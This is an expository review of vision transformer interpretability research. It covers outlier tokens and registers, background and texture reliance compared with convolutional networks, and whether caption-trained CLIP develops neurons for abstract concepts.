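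The researchers trained linear models to read different kinds of information from outliers and normal patches.

| Test on a single token | Normal patch | Outlier |
|---|---|---|
| Finding its position in the image | 41.7% | 22.8% |
| Error in reconstructing its pixels | 18.38 | 25.23 |
| Classifying ImageNet photographs | 65.8% | 69.0% |
| Classifying cars | 10.8% | 85.2% |

The outliers contain less information than normal patches about their own patch but far more about the whole image, at least for fine distinctions such as those between cars. Normal patches also do fairly well on ImageNet while retaining information about their position, which supports the idea that one token can hold both local and global information.

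Darcet and colleagues proposed adding a few extra tokens, called registers, that don't belong to any patch. Models trained with registers no longer had outliers among their patches, and their accuracy stayed about the same or improved slightly.

Among the DINOv2 models, only the three largest had outliers, but size doesn't fully explain them. Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, also found outliers in the Small version of DeiT3, a ViT trained on class labels, and in the Base version of OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP. They found none in the Base version of DINOv2 or in DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2.

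These results contradict Ghiasi and colleagues' general claim that ViTs preserve the positions of patches "instead of using them as global information stores". In models with outliers, a small share of patches do store global information. The claim still holds for the large majority of patches, and none of the register studies tested the ViT-B/16 that Ghiasi and colleagues used.

Their experiments couldn't have ruled out such stores of information. The covering test is insensitive to a few unusual patches. When they kept CLS apart, the patches could still exchange information in blocks 1 to 11, so a few patches might have collected information about the whole photograph, which then passed to CLS in block 12. In that case, the 78.61% would come partly from pooling before block 12.

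Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, let CLS attend only to the patches or only to the registers in the last attention layer of DINOv2 models with registers, and compared each result with the normal output. In the Small and Base models, the patches alone gave almost the same representation as the full set of tokens. In the Large and Giant models they did not, and in the Giant model the registers matched the normal output better than the patches did. Last-layer pooling of patches therefore seems a reasonable description of a Base model such as ViT-B/16, though DINOv2 is trained differently. In larger models, much of the global information is already in place before the last layer. Lappe and Giese report that CLS itself can act as a register in large models that have none.

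Outliers also matter for anyone who visualizes feedforward neurons. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) traced the outliers in OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16 to fewer than ten neurons in the feedforward part of layer 6. Copying these neurons' highest activation to another patch and setting them to zero everywhere else moved the outliers to that patch. The same method could arrange outliers in the shape of a heart or move them to an extra token outside the image. Switching the neurons off reduced accuracy on ImageNet by about 20%, so the network depends on having outliers somewhere.

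The activation maps of these neurons match the positions of the outliers almost perfectly. Outliers tend to appear in plain backgrounds, so a viewer might mistake such a neuron for a detector of sky or blank walls, and a synthesized image could strengthen that impression. Comparing the activation map with a map of token norms would reveal the error.

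## Do transformers use backgrounds and fine texture differently?

Some transformer features respond to the background of an image. In layer 6 of ViT-B/16, Ghiasi and colleagues found one that seems to detect grass together with snow. The photograph that activates it most shows a wolf, and the activation map covers the surroundings but none of the patches that contain the animal. The group also noticed that images synthesized from ViTs consistently had better backgrounds than those from convolutional networks, so they tested how much each kind of network depends on backgrounds and on fine texture. The ViTs were less affected when either was missing, but they had also been trained on more than ten times as many photographs. In later comparisons with better-matched training and modern convolutional networks, the differences are small and transformers don't always do better.

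### Covering the object or the background

Some ImageNet photographs come with bounding boxes, rectangles around the labelled object. Ghiasi and colleagues made two versions of each training photograph that has them, one with everything outside the boxes masked and one with everything inside masked. Four ViTs and four convolutional networks classified both versions and the original. An answer counted as correct if the right class was among the network's top five. The last two columns of the table give accuracy as a percentage of the same network's accuracy on full photographs.

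| Network | Full photograph | Object only | Background only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | 99.57 | 96.18 | 33.69 |
| ViT-B/16 | 99.22 | 95.64 | 31.59 |
| ViT-L/32 | 99.32 | 93.89 | 31.07 |
| ViT-B/32 | 98.44 | 93.91 | 28.10 |
| **Average of ViTs** | 99.14 | 94.91 | 31.11 |
| ResNet-152 | 98.85 | 90.74 | 19.68 |
| ResNet-50 | 98.00 | 89.69 | 18.69 |
| DenseNet-121 | 96.55 | 89.58 | 17.53 |
| MobileNetV2 | 96.09 | 86.84 | 15.94 |
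| **Average of convolutional networks** | 97.37 | 89.21 | 17.96 |

When the background was masked, ViT-B/16 lost 4.4% of its accuracy and ResNet-50 lost 10.3%. The average loss was 5.1% for the ViTs and 10.8% for the convolutional networks. When the object was masked instead, they lost 68.9% and 82.0%, respectively. With either one masked, the weakest ViT did better than the strongest convolutional network.

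Ghiasi and colleagues conclude that ViTs use the background better than convolutional networks do and also depend on it less. Both can be true, because a network may be able to use the background without needing it when the object is visible. But the results also fit a simpler explanation, that ViTs cope better when any large part of a photograph is missing. Besides removing information, masking adds a blank area with sharp edges, which may disrupt convolutional networks more than ViTs.

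Ghiasi and colleagues point out that the boxes are imperfect. A box around the wolf also contains some of the grass and snow at its feet, which could help a network that uses backgrounds well, even in the object-only version. Much less of the object appears in the background-only version, because an object normally lies entirely inside its box, so the background-only column is more trustworthy. However, the blank rectangle still shows the object's position, size and proportions, which might help a network tell a bottle from a snake.

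All eight networks had also presumably trained on these photographs, which would help explain why even the weakest scored 96% on the originals. Some of the accuracy on the masked versions may therefore come from memorization, and ViT-B/16 may memorize more than ResNet-50 because it has more than three times as many parameters. Photographs that none of the networks had trained on would make a better test.

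### Unequal training data

The most serious confound is the amount of training data. Ghiasi and colleagues took their ViTs from a code library, *PyTorch Pretrained ViT*, whose documentation describes training on ImageNet-21k. According to DeepInfra's *vit base patch16 384*, a copy of a model card for ViT-B/16, that dataset has 14 million photographs in 21,843 classes, and the model was then fine-tuned on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1k. The convolutional networks came from torchvision, whose usual weights for these models were trained only on the 1.3 million photographs of ImageNet-1k. The extra labels may also have taught the ViTs to recognize many things that appear in backgrounds.

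Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, criticize an earlier comparison of the two architectures for the same mismatch. The size of the mismatch's effect is uncertain. Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, measured "object focus", which is higher when a network loses less accuracy after the original background is replaced with one from another class. Training on ImageNet-21k instead of ImageNet-1k raised object focus from 0.93 to 0.95 for convolutional networks and from 0.94 to 0.95 for transformers, but neither increase was significant. Object focus also doesn't measure how well a network can classify from the background alone.

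One could now repeat the masking experiment without this confound. PyTorch's *torchvision.models.vit_b_16* documents a ViT-B/16 trained from scratch on ImageNet-1k with a modified DeiT recipe. If this version also kept about 30% of its accuracy with only the background visible, the extra data could not be the main reason for the ViTs' lead.

### Backgrounds in better-matched comparisons

A fair comparison has to match the networks' designs and training recipes as well as their data. ResNet-50 is several years older than the ViT, and its usual training recipe is simpler. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) introduced ConvNeXt, which is better suited to the comparison. The paper gradually modernized a convolutional network towards the design of a transformer, but kept convolution instead of attention.

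Pinto and colleagues compared networks that were all pretrained on ImageNet-21k and fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k. They tested them on photographs with swapped backgrounds, taken either from the same class or from a random different class. The difference in accuracy between these two cases is the background gap, and a large gap means a misleading background often changes the network's answer. The table also gives their results on cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. The score is the share of images the network assigns to the class of the shape.

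| Network | Type | Background gap (points) | Cue-conflict score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiT-R50×1 | Convolutional (ResNet) | 7.00 | 31.09% |
| ConvNeXt-B | Convolutional | 3.53 | 30.63% |
| ConvNeXt-L | Convolutional | 3.56 | 35.16% |
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer | 4.34 | 30.78% |
| ViT-L/16 | Transformer | 4.00 | 47.19% |
| Swin-B | Transformer | 4.47 | 26.95% |
| Swin-L | Transformer | 4.52 | 30.08% |

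The ResNet has the largest background gap even though it was trained on the same data, so extra data alone doesn't remove the older design's weakness. But ConvNeXt has a smaller gap than any of the transformers, which shows that a network can be less affected by misleading backgrounds without using attention.

Hesse and colleagues found a small difference in the other direction. They compared transformers with convolutional networks of closely matched size from 2020 or later. Average object focus was 0.93 for the transformers and 0.92 for the convolutional networks. The difference was statistically significant, but they urge caution because they had less control over other variables than in their other experiments. In both studies, transformers and modern convolutional networks differ by only about one point.

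Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, avoided the problem with boxes by collecting exact outlines of the objects in about 26,000 photographs. They added random noise to either the object or the background. Let a_obj be the accuracy with noise on the object, a_back the accuracy with noise on the background, and ā their average. Their measure of how much more the object matters is

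RFS = (a_back − a_obj) / (2 · min(ā, 1 − ā)).

For example, accuracies of 90% with a noisy background and 70% with a noisy object give a score of 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. A score of zero means that both kinds of noise lower accuracy equally.

With weak noise, transformers sometimes scored lower than ResNets, so they relied relatively more on the background. As the noise became stronger, the transformers' scores rose while the ResNets' scores stayed about the same. DeiT, which was trained only on ImageNet-1k, scored much lower than the ViTs trained on ImageNet-21k. Moayeri and colleagues suspect that DeiT's heavy data augmentation is the cause, though the smaller dataset could also be responsible. Either way, differences in training led transformers with very similar designs to score considerably differently.

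The transformers also did well when grey replaced the whole background, which fits the idea that they simply tolerate missing regions. *Finding Differences Between Transformers and ConvNets Using Counterfactual Simulation Testing* (2022) offers some support from two modern models, since ConvNeXt lost accuracy much faster than Swin when random patches were missing. However, ConvNeXt was more robust than Swin V2, a newer version of Swin, in simulated scenes where something blocked the view of the object. Models that tolerate blank patches therefore don't necessarily tolerate more natural kinds of missing information.

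None of these studies repeats the background-only test with matched data. They show that transformers aren't generally less misled by backgrounds than modern convolutional networks, but a ViT might still predict the class more accurately from a background alone.

### Removing fine detail

Ghiasi and colleagues tested the use of texture by removing fine detail from ImageNet photographs with a low-pass filter,

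x_low = F⁻¹(m ⊙ F(x)),

where F is the Fourier transform and the mask m is 1 for slow waves and 0 for fast ones. The ResNets lost much of their accuracy, while the ViTs were far less affected. If these were the same ViTs as in the masking experiment, the difference in training data applies here too.

*Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs* (2021) reports the same result with other photographs. In its opposite test, which kept only the fine detail, the ViTs lost accuracy fastest. This suggests that ViTs rely more on coarse structure, rather than just being more robust to any kind of filtering.

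The result doesn't hold equally for all transformers. In *Improving Vision Transformers by Revisiting High-frequency Components* (2022), three transformer variants did about as well as ViT-B with only the coarse content, but better than ViT-B with only the fine detail. The researchers attribute this to convolution-like operations in one variant and to feature maps at several scales in the other two, one of which is Swin.

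*Towards Building More Robust Models with Frequency Bias* (2023) describes a possible mechanism, summarizing evidence that ViT blocks weaken rapid variation across the feature map while convolutional networks amplify it. Attention weights are positive and add up to one, so attention computes weighted averages. If two neighbouring tokens have the values 1 and −1, and each gives a weight of 0.7 to itself and 0.3 to the other, attention produces 0.4 and −0.4. The contrast between them shrinks, whereas two tokens that both had the value 1 would stay at 1.

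However, this averaging reduces differences between patches, and much of the texture in fur or gravel is finer than 16 pixels, so it lies within a patch. The patch embedding encodes that detail in the token's 768 numbers before any attention is applied. Averaging across patches therefore can't fully explain why a ViT tolerates the loss of fine texture.

### Why do optimized images still contain fine patterns?

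Fel and colleagues found too much high-frequency energy in class images from a ViT. This seems to conflict with the low-pass result, but filtering a photograph tests whether the network needs fine detail to recognize the class, whereas gradient ascent adds any pattern that raises the score, even if the network doesn't need it.

Let c be the strength of a coarse pattern and f that of a fine one, and suppose that the score is

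a = 10 · min(c, 1) + f.

A photograph with c = 1 and f = 0.2 scores 10.2. Filtering out the fine pattern lowers the score to 10, a loss of only 2%. In gradient ascent, raising c above 1 doesn't increase the score, but f can keep growing. At f = 20 the score is 30, and most of the image is fine pattern. Fine waves also far outnumber slow ones. Only about one wave in 16 is slow, meaning below a quarter of the maximum frequency both horizontally and vertically, so many weak responses to fine waves can add up.

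*On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) complicates this explanation. It describes attacks that use a network's gradient to find small changes to a photograph that make the network misclassify it. When these changes contained only high frequencies, ViTs resisted them better than convolutional networks did. Attacks that follow a ViT's gradient may therefore exploit fine detail less effectively, at least near real photographs. But feature visualization doesn't have to stay close to a photograph, so even a weak response to fine detail could build up to a large effect. Measuring the frequencies in both kinds of network's gradients throughout the search would test this.

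### Texture in better-matched comparisons

Transformers keep their advantage over older ResNets when both are trained with the same recipe. In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (2021), DeiT scored higher than these ResNets on Stylized-ImageNet, which replaces the natural textures of photographs with those of paintings. The small version of DeiT also did better than a ResNet almost twice its size.

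Modern convolutional networks do much better. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) tested networks on 800 photographs in 16 categories. They suppressed texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but largely preserves edges. In a separate test, they disrupted local shapes by cutting each photograph into a 6 × 6 grid and shuffling the pieces. The table shows the share of its original accuracy that each network kept.

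| Network | Texture suppressed | Local shape disrupted |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, basic recipe | 79.5% | 27.6% |
| ResNet-50, modern recipe | 86.7% | 61.8% |
| ConvNeXt | 91.0% | 60.6% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 92.5% | 64.7% |
| ViT | 92.1% | 63.6% |
| DeiT | 92.6% | 73.0% |
| Swin | 90.6% | 71.3% |

When texture was missing, changing only the training recipe closed more than half of the gap between the old ResNet-50 and the ViT, and ConvNeXtV2 closed the rest. All the networks lost more accuracy from shuffling than from smoothing, so Burgert and colleagues argue that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, not texture. The comparison isn't fully controlled, because the ViT is about three times the size of the ConvNeXts and the networks may differ in their pretraining data.

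Vishniakov, Shen and Liu (2023), in *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP*, compared two closely matched networks, ConvNeXt-B and a ViT-B/16 trained with an improved recipe. Both had trained on ImageNet-21k and reached 85.5% accuracy on ImageNet-1k. On cue-conflict images, the ViT chose the shape over the texture more often than ConvNeXt-B did. Pinto and colleagues, however, had found almost identical scores for networks of these two designs, 30.63% and 30.78%.

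The two results may differ because of the ViT's training recipe or the scoring. Suppose a network assigns 31 of 100 images to the shape's class, 49 to the texture's class and 20 to neither. Its accuracy for shape is 31%, the kind of score Pinto and colleagues used. The usual shape bias leaves out the 20 other answers and gives 31/80, or 39%. The larger comparison by Hesse and colleagues found no significant difference in average shape bias between transformers (0.32) and convolutional networks (0.29).

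Cue-conflict images may also be a poor test of texture use. Burgert and colleagues point out that the texture often covers the background as well as the object, and that it still contains colours and pieces of shapes from the class it was taken from. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) proposes a different benchmark, on which Swin is more sensitive to shape than the plain ViT. But on the cue-conflict images used by Pinto and colleagues, Swin-B had the lowest shape score of all the networks, including the ResNets.

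## Does training on captions produce more semantic features?

Ghiasi and colleagues found neurons in CLIP's caption-trained vision transformers that seem to respond to ideas such as death and music, and reported that transformers trained only as image classifiers lack them. Other work partly supports this claim, showing that captions make a network more likely to group images by what they show and by the words written in them, and that a convolutional network trained on captions has similar neurons. But none of the studies below compares the number of neurons for abstract ideas in networks trained on the same images with and without captions.

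### Neurons for death, music and many copies

Ghiasi and colleagues also applied their ViT visualization method to CLIP's image encoders. The table describes five of the neurons they show. The death and music neurons are in layer 10, and the neuron for side-by-side images is in layer 5.

| Suggested meaning | Synthesized image | Photographs that activate the neuron most |
|---|---|---|
| Death ("morbidity") | Skulls beside tombstones | Bloody weapons, zombies, skeletons |
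| Music | A disco ball | Boomboxes, speakers, a record player, recording equipment, a performer |
| Images side by side | Areas with sharp boundaries | Adjacent pictures of an airport, the steps of taking an iPod apart |
| View from above | A scene from a raised viewpoint | Scenes from a raised viewpoint |
| Many copies of one thing | A crowd of people | Groups of various identical objects |

Ghiasi and colleagues attribute these neurons to CLIP's training task. A classifier only has to produce a label such as "bird", but the captions CLIP matches to images may also contain adjectives and prepositions. A neuron for raised viewpoints could help match a photograph with the words "from above", and a neuron for adjacent pictures could help with "before and after" or "step-by-step". Ghiasi and colleagues also think CLIP needs broader categories to organize the objects it recognizes, because there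 are far more possible captions than the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

The photographs show that the neuron for many copies responds more to repetition than to what is repeated. It would be easy to mistake for a people detector from its synthesized image alone, which shows a crowd.

### What the variety of the photographs shows

The less the photographs that activate a neuron resemble each other, the harder it is to explain its response by a visual pattern. If every photograph for the first neuron had shown a skull, the neuron might simply respond to pale round shapes with two dark holes. But skeletons, zombies and bloody weapons have little in common in shape, so their shared connection to death is a more plausible explanation. The same argument applies to the record player and the performer.

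However, the variety of the photographs isn't enough to show that the neuron responds to a concept. They might look alike in a way that viewers miss, such as being dark with some red. Or the neuron might be polysemantic, responding separately to skulls, tombstones and blood rather than to death in general. New test images could distinguish these explanations, and the table shows the results expected under each.

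| What the neuron responds to | A dark red restaurant | A hearse in daylight | The printed word "funeral" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shared look | Strong | Weak | Weak |
| Skulls, tombstones and blood, separately | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| Death in general | Weak | Strong | Probably strong |

Ghiasi and colleagues don't report any tests of this kind. For each of the two layer-10 neurons, they show seven of the ten photographs that activate it most, so readers can't check whether the other three fit.

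The neuron for side-by-side images may simply respond to a long, straight boundary between two areas of different colour, whether or not the boundary separates two pictures. If it also fires for a single photograph with a straight strip of plain colour down the middle, there is no need to suppose that it represents a sequence of events.

### How common are such neurons?

The five examples don't show how common such neurons are in CLIP. A Base-size encoder has 36,864 feedforward neurons, and Ghiasi and colleagues don't say how many they inspected or how many seemed to represent an abstract idea.

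The lack of a count is an even greater problem for the claim that classifiers have no such neurons. Suppose layer 10 of a classifier also had two such neurons among its 3,072. Someone who inspected a random half of the layer would miss both about a quarter of the time. To cut that risk to 5%, they would need to inspect almost 2,400 neurons. Ghiasi and colleagues published many images from both kinds of model, but they don't describe a search of this size.

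*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* comes closest to counting semantic features, in its survey of SAE features. It has one category for concrete, identifiable objects and another, called "semantic", for high-level concepts that may be hard to put into a single word. A feature for death would presumably count as semantic. The mix of categories was similar in CLIP and the two models trained without captions, so CLIP doesn't appear to be dominated by a kind of feature that the others lack.

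The survey could still have missed a small difference. If 1% of a layer's features stood for abstract ideas, the sample of 200 would contain none of them 13% of the time (0.99²⁰⁰). The "semantic" category is also broad. One of the supervised ViT's features in layer 5 responds to the foreheads of many different animals, a general concept but much less abstract than death.

Networks trained without captions can also have units with broad labels. In *LINE*, Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026) describe a method in which a language model proposes a label for a neuron, an image generator makes five pictures of what the label describes, and the neuron's average activation on those pictures becomes the label's score. The language model then uses the scores to propose a better label. They tested the method on ResNets and a ViT trained on class labels, and on DINOv3. One neuron that seemed to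 respond to pool tables responded more strongly to weightlifting, and they give "physical exercise" as an example of a more general label.

This is weak evidence that these networks represent the general idea. In the method's last step, the language model generalizes from the three best labels, so some of the breadth comes from the procedure. If the generator draws weightlifters for "physical exercise", that label will score high for a neuron that detects weightlifting. But the result shows that the absence of abstract units in classifiers needs a proper test.

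### The same kind of neuron in a convolutional network

Neurons of this kind don't require a transformer. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, had already found them in a version of CLIP with a ResNet image encoder. OpenAI's own account of the work, *Multimodal neurons*, identifies the network as RN50x4, an enlarged ResNet-50. The researchers studied it with activation maximization and natural exemplars, and found most of its neurons easy to interpret.

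Goh and colleagues' best-known example is a Spider-Man neuron, which responds to photographs of spiders and of the character in costume, to drawings of him, and to an image of the written word "spider". They called such neurons "multimodal", by analogy with cells in the human brain that respond to photographs, drawings and the written name of a particular person.

A response to text is stronger evidence that a feature represents a concept than responses to a variety of photographs. A drawing of Spider-Man has the same red and blue costume as a photograph, so a visual pattern could explain both responses. But the letters of "spider" look nothing like a spider or a costume. The network must have learned to connect them, and captions are an obvious source for that connection, because a word visible in an image often appears in its caption too.

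This connection also affects how CLIP classifies images. After Alec Radford, one of the researchers, noticed that CLIP was learning to read, the group showed that text placed in an image can make CLIP misclassify the image. A written word and a picture of the thing it names can therefore have similar effects on the network's output.

Goh and colleagues also studied images that activate a neuron less strongly. They labelled more than 1,500 images by hand for neurons related to geographical regions, Donald Trump and mental health, and estimated how likely an image is to show a given subject at each level of activation. If 45 of 50 images in a high range of activation show the subject, for example, the estimate for that range is 90%. Comparing ranges then shows whether the estimate falls gradually or suddenly at lower activations. They found that some neurons respond to different things at medium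 and at high activation, which the strongest examples alone would not show. Ghiasi and colleagues give no such estimates for their CLIP neurons.

The ResNet result shows that these neurons can develop without a transformer. It can't show whether they are equally common in transformers and convolutional networks, since that would require counting them in both. It also can't separate the effect of captions from the effect of CLIP's data.

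### One concept or several unrelated meanings?

Many CLIP neurons respond to a mixture of things that doesn't add up to a concept. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, studied what feedforward neurons contribute to the output of CLIP's ViTs. A neuron has almost no direct effect on the output. It mainly adds something to the patch tokens, which attention heads in later layers then carry to the CLS token. The total effect through these heads for an image I is

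φ(I) = Σ pᵢ(I) · aᵢₕ(I) · P Wₕ w,

summed over all tokens i and all later heads h. Here pᵢ is the neuron's activation at token i, aᵢₕ is the attention that CLS pays to that token in head h, and w is the vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream. Wₕ combines the head's value and output matrices, and P projects the result into the space that CLIP's images and captions share. (The formula leaves out layer normalization.)

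Only pᵢ and aᵢₕ depend on the image. Gandelsman and colleagues found that a neuron's effects on different images lie mostly along one direction r, so they could replace φ(I) with a multiple of r plus a constant and lose very little accuracy on ImageNet. Because r lies in the same space as the captions, one can describe it as a weighted sum of a few text vectors:

r ≈ γ₁T(t₁) + γ₂T(t₂) + ...,

where T(t) is the text encoder's vector for a description t. An algorithm selects the descriptions from a large list. The next table gives some of the highest-ranked descriptions for three neurons in layer 9 of CLIP's ViT-B/32.

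| Neuron | From a list of image descriptions | From a list of common words |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Falling snowflakes, a person in extreme weather, a holiday service | snowy, frost, closings, advent |
| 2137 | A lime garnish, candies in glass containers, a melting popsicle | refreshments, gelatin, sour, cosmopolitan |
| 2914 | A stretch limousine, a suit with pinstripes, a celebrity caricature, a Bullmastiff's neck folds | motorhome, yacht, cirrus, cabriolet |

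Neuron 4 could well represent winter. With neuron 2914, a viewer might easily find a concept where there may be none. Someone who saw only a limousine, a pinstriped suit and a yacht would probably suggest "luxury", but the dog's neck and the cirrus clouds don't fit. Seeing more of what activates the neuron for death could raise the same doubt about it.

Gandelsman and colleagues conclude that CLIP's neurons are polysemantic, often with unrelated meanings such as ships and cars. They used these overlaps to generate images that CLIP misclassifies, by including things that share neurons with the wrong class. Their success suggests that the overlaps influence CLIP's output. They also found that each neuron has a significant effect on fewer than 2% of images, so a neuron can be highly selective without having a single meaning.

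The method may exaggerate how mixed a neuron's meanings are. The examples above use 128 descriptions per neuron. Because no description matches r exactly, the algorithm adds more to improve the fit, even if the neuron has one clear meaning. The method also describes what a neuron contributes to the output, which may differ from what activates it, although Gandelsman and colleagues checked that the descriptions correspond to the images that activate the neurons.

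Neurons with mixed meanings also occur in networks trained without captions. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024) reports that many neurons in intermediate layers encode several unrelated concepts, with examples from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. One neuron responds to polka dots and to metal textures, mainly in black and white. Superposition could explain the mixed meanings in both this network and CLIP. CLIP may simply have more kinds of feature to store, but none of these studies tests that.

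### Captions or data?

CLIP and the classifiers also learned from different images. The original CLIP was trained on 400 million images from the web, about 29 times as many as ImageNet-21k contains. A network trained on many film posters, album covers and Halloween costumes might develop features for death and music even without captions. The comparison by Ghiasi and colleagues can't rule this out.

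In *Data or Language Supervision*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained two networks to separate these causes. Both were ViT-B/16 models trained on the same 10 million web images for 20 epochs, with the same optimizer and learning rate. One learned to match the images with their captions, as CLIP does. The other used DINO's method, which learns from different views of the same image and uses no text. The first four rows of the table give the accuracy of a linear classifier trained on each network's output. The last row gives the accuracy on questions about text in images after each network was connected to a language model.

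| Test | Trained with captions (CLIP) | Trained without captions (DINO) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 65.8% | 66.4% |
| Car models | 74.7% | 54.1% |
| Bird species | 52.3% | 43.0% |
| Flower species | 78.7% | 80.7% |
| Questions about text in images | 47.5% | 40.0% |

The networks were equally good at general classification, so overall ability alone doesn't explain their other differences. Training on captions helped greatly with distinguishing car models and bird species, but not flowers. This suggests that captions help most with distinctions people tend to put into words, though confirming this would require examining the captions.

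Liu and colleagues then looked for pairs of images whose cosine similarity was above 0.8 in either CLIP or DINO and below 0.5 in the other. The pairs that were similar only in CLIP showed the same kind of object or contained the same text, often in different styles. The pairs that were similar only in DINO had similar colours or styles. This is the best evidence that captions themselves, and not just the data, lead a network to organize images by meaning.

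Their numerical check is less convincing. The average similarity between images of different letters and digits was 0.713 in CLIP and 0.877 in DINO, so CLIP separated the characters more clearly. For simple patterns such as grids and dots, the averages were 0.497 in CLIP and 0.478 in DINO. Liu and colleagues take the second result as evidence that DINO is more sensitive to visual structure, but a difference of 0.019 on a small set of images could easily be due to chance. The difference for letters and digits is much larger, but it supports the claim about text better than the claim about concepts in general.

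The experiment also doesn't fully answer the original question. It compares training on captions with training without labels, whereas Ghiasi and colleagues compared captions with class labels, which also train a network to group visually different images. And it examines whole embeddings, so it can't show whether captions create single neurons for abstract ideas. A network can place a skull and a tombstone close together because many neurons respond similarly to both, even if no single neuron represents death.

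### How concrete cues lead to an abstract concept

Death and anger have no appearance of their own, so a network can recognize them only through things it can see. In *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026) traced how this happens. They borrow the term "metonymy" from linguistics, where it means referring to something through something closely related, as when "the crown" stands for the monarchy. In an icon for "angry", the cues might be flames, an upset face and a reddish colour.

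They collected about 270,000 icons for 1,355 words that people rate as fairly abstract but easy to picture. Their main experiments used CLIP's ViT-B/32 architecture, in an open version trained on a different dataset. At each layer they trained a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts the output of the feedforward part from its input. They then traced each recognized concept backwards through these features. If a feature s has activation aₛ, its contribution to a later feature t is

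A = aₛ · ∂aₜ/∂aₛ.

Each feature passes its share of the credit back to the features that contributed positively to it, in proportion to their contributions. Suppose "angry" receives 3 from a fire feature and 1 from a frown feature. The fire feature then gets 75% of the credit and the frown feature gets 25%. If the fire feature received 2 from orange areas and 1 from jagged edges, its 75% is split into 50% for the orange areas and 25% for the jagged edges.

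Features for colours, shapes and other simple properties had the largest share of the credit in every layer, but the shares for objects, written text and abstract concepts grew gradually with depth. When Ding and colleagues added fairly strong noise to the paths with the most credit, which carried half of the total, the probability of the right concept fell by a factor of more than seven. Similar noise on randomly chosen features had almost no effect, so these paths matter for the result.

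Three people also judged 300 of the strongest links between a cue and a concept. Where at least two agreed, they found a specific relation between the two in 74.6% of cases, compared with 22.9% for mismatched pairs. People would therefore also recognize many of the cues as standing for the concept.

These findings may explain the neuron for death. Skulls, tombstones and blood may each raise its activation, so that any of them can make it fire. If so, the difference between a concept and a list of cues is partly one of degree. A neuron that responds to three cues can be described by listing them, but if it also responds to hearses, wreaths and the word "funeral", "death" is a better description.

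The feature names make the paths look somewhat tidier than they are. GPT-5-nano listed what was visible in each icon, and a feature could get a name only from that icon's list. A feature that responds to both red things and circles is therefore called "red" when the icon contains no circle. This is a sensible way to describe one image, but it hides the feature's other meaning. Icons are also much simpler than photographs and often follow fixed conventions, as Ding and colleagues acknowledge.

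Ding and colleagues found broadly similar paths in DINOv2, which learned without captions. DINOv2 has no text encoder, so it has no output for "angry". In one version of the test, they used the average embedding of the icons for "angry" instead. An icon with flames can match that average because many of the other icons also contain flames, even if the network doesn't represent anger. The result shows that simple visual cues lead to more complex ones in both networks, but it doesn't show that the networks share a representation of the concept or that captions are unnecessary for learning one.

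The two networks differed more clearly when the icons contained words. CLIP often went from simple shapes to features for text and then to the concept, while DINOv2 did this much less often. The link between written words and their meanings is the best-supported effect of training on captions, given this result, the results of Liu and colleagues, and the Spider-Man neuron.

Ding and colleagues also tested whether CLIP's cues come from words that often occur together in captions. They compared each cue's credit with how strongly its name is associated with the abstract word in the captions of about a billion images. The rank correlation averaged only about 0.07, and hardly any correlations for single concepts remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. They conclude that co-occurrence in captions can't adequately explain the paths.

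Captions may still play a part. For example, a picture of a furious cartoon face surrounded by flames may have the caption "so angry today", which doesn't mention fire. CLIP could learn to connect anger with fire from the image and caption together, but counting which words appear in the same caption would miss that connection.

### An abstract feature may be hard to read

In the 2026 study by Colin and colleagues, people understood the features of CLIP's ViT-B/16 less well than those of a supervised ViT of the same size. This result is compatible with the findings of Ghiasi and colleagues, because a feature can represent an abstract concept and still be difficult for people to recognize from examples.

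The tasks in that study may even put abstract features at a disadvantage. Dogs' noses are easy to click on, but a feature for music might fire on a loudspeaker in one photograph and on a singer in another, and a feature for many copies of an object might fire across the whole image. People could understand either feature and still click in the wrong place. But the lower scores don't show that CLIP's features are more abstract, because polysemantic features would also be hard to locate and describe.

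Features can also be easy to interpret without being abstract, like the neuron for shopping carts that Ghiasi and colleagues found in a supervised ViT. And a viewer who quickly names a CLIP neuron may be claiming more than the evidence supports. The images for the layer-5 neuron clearly show sharp boundaries, but only further tests could show whether the neuron is related to "before and after".
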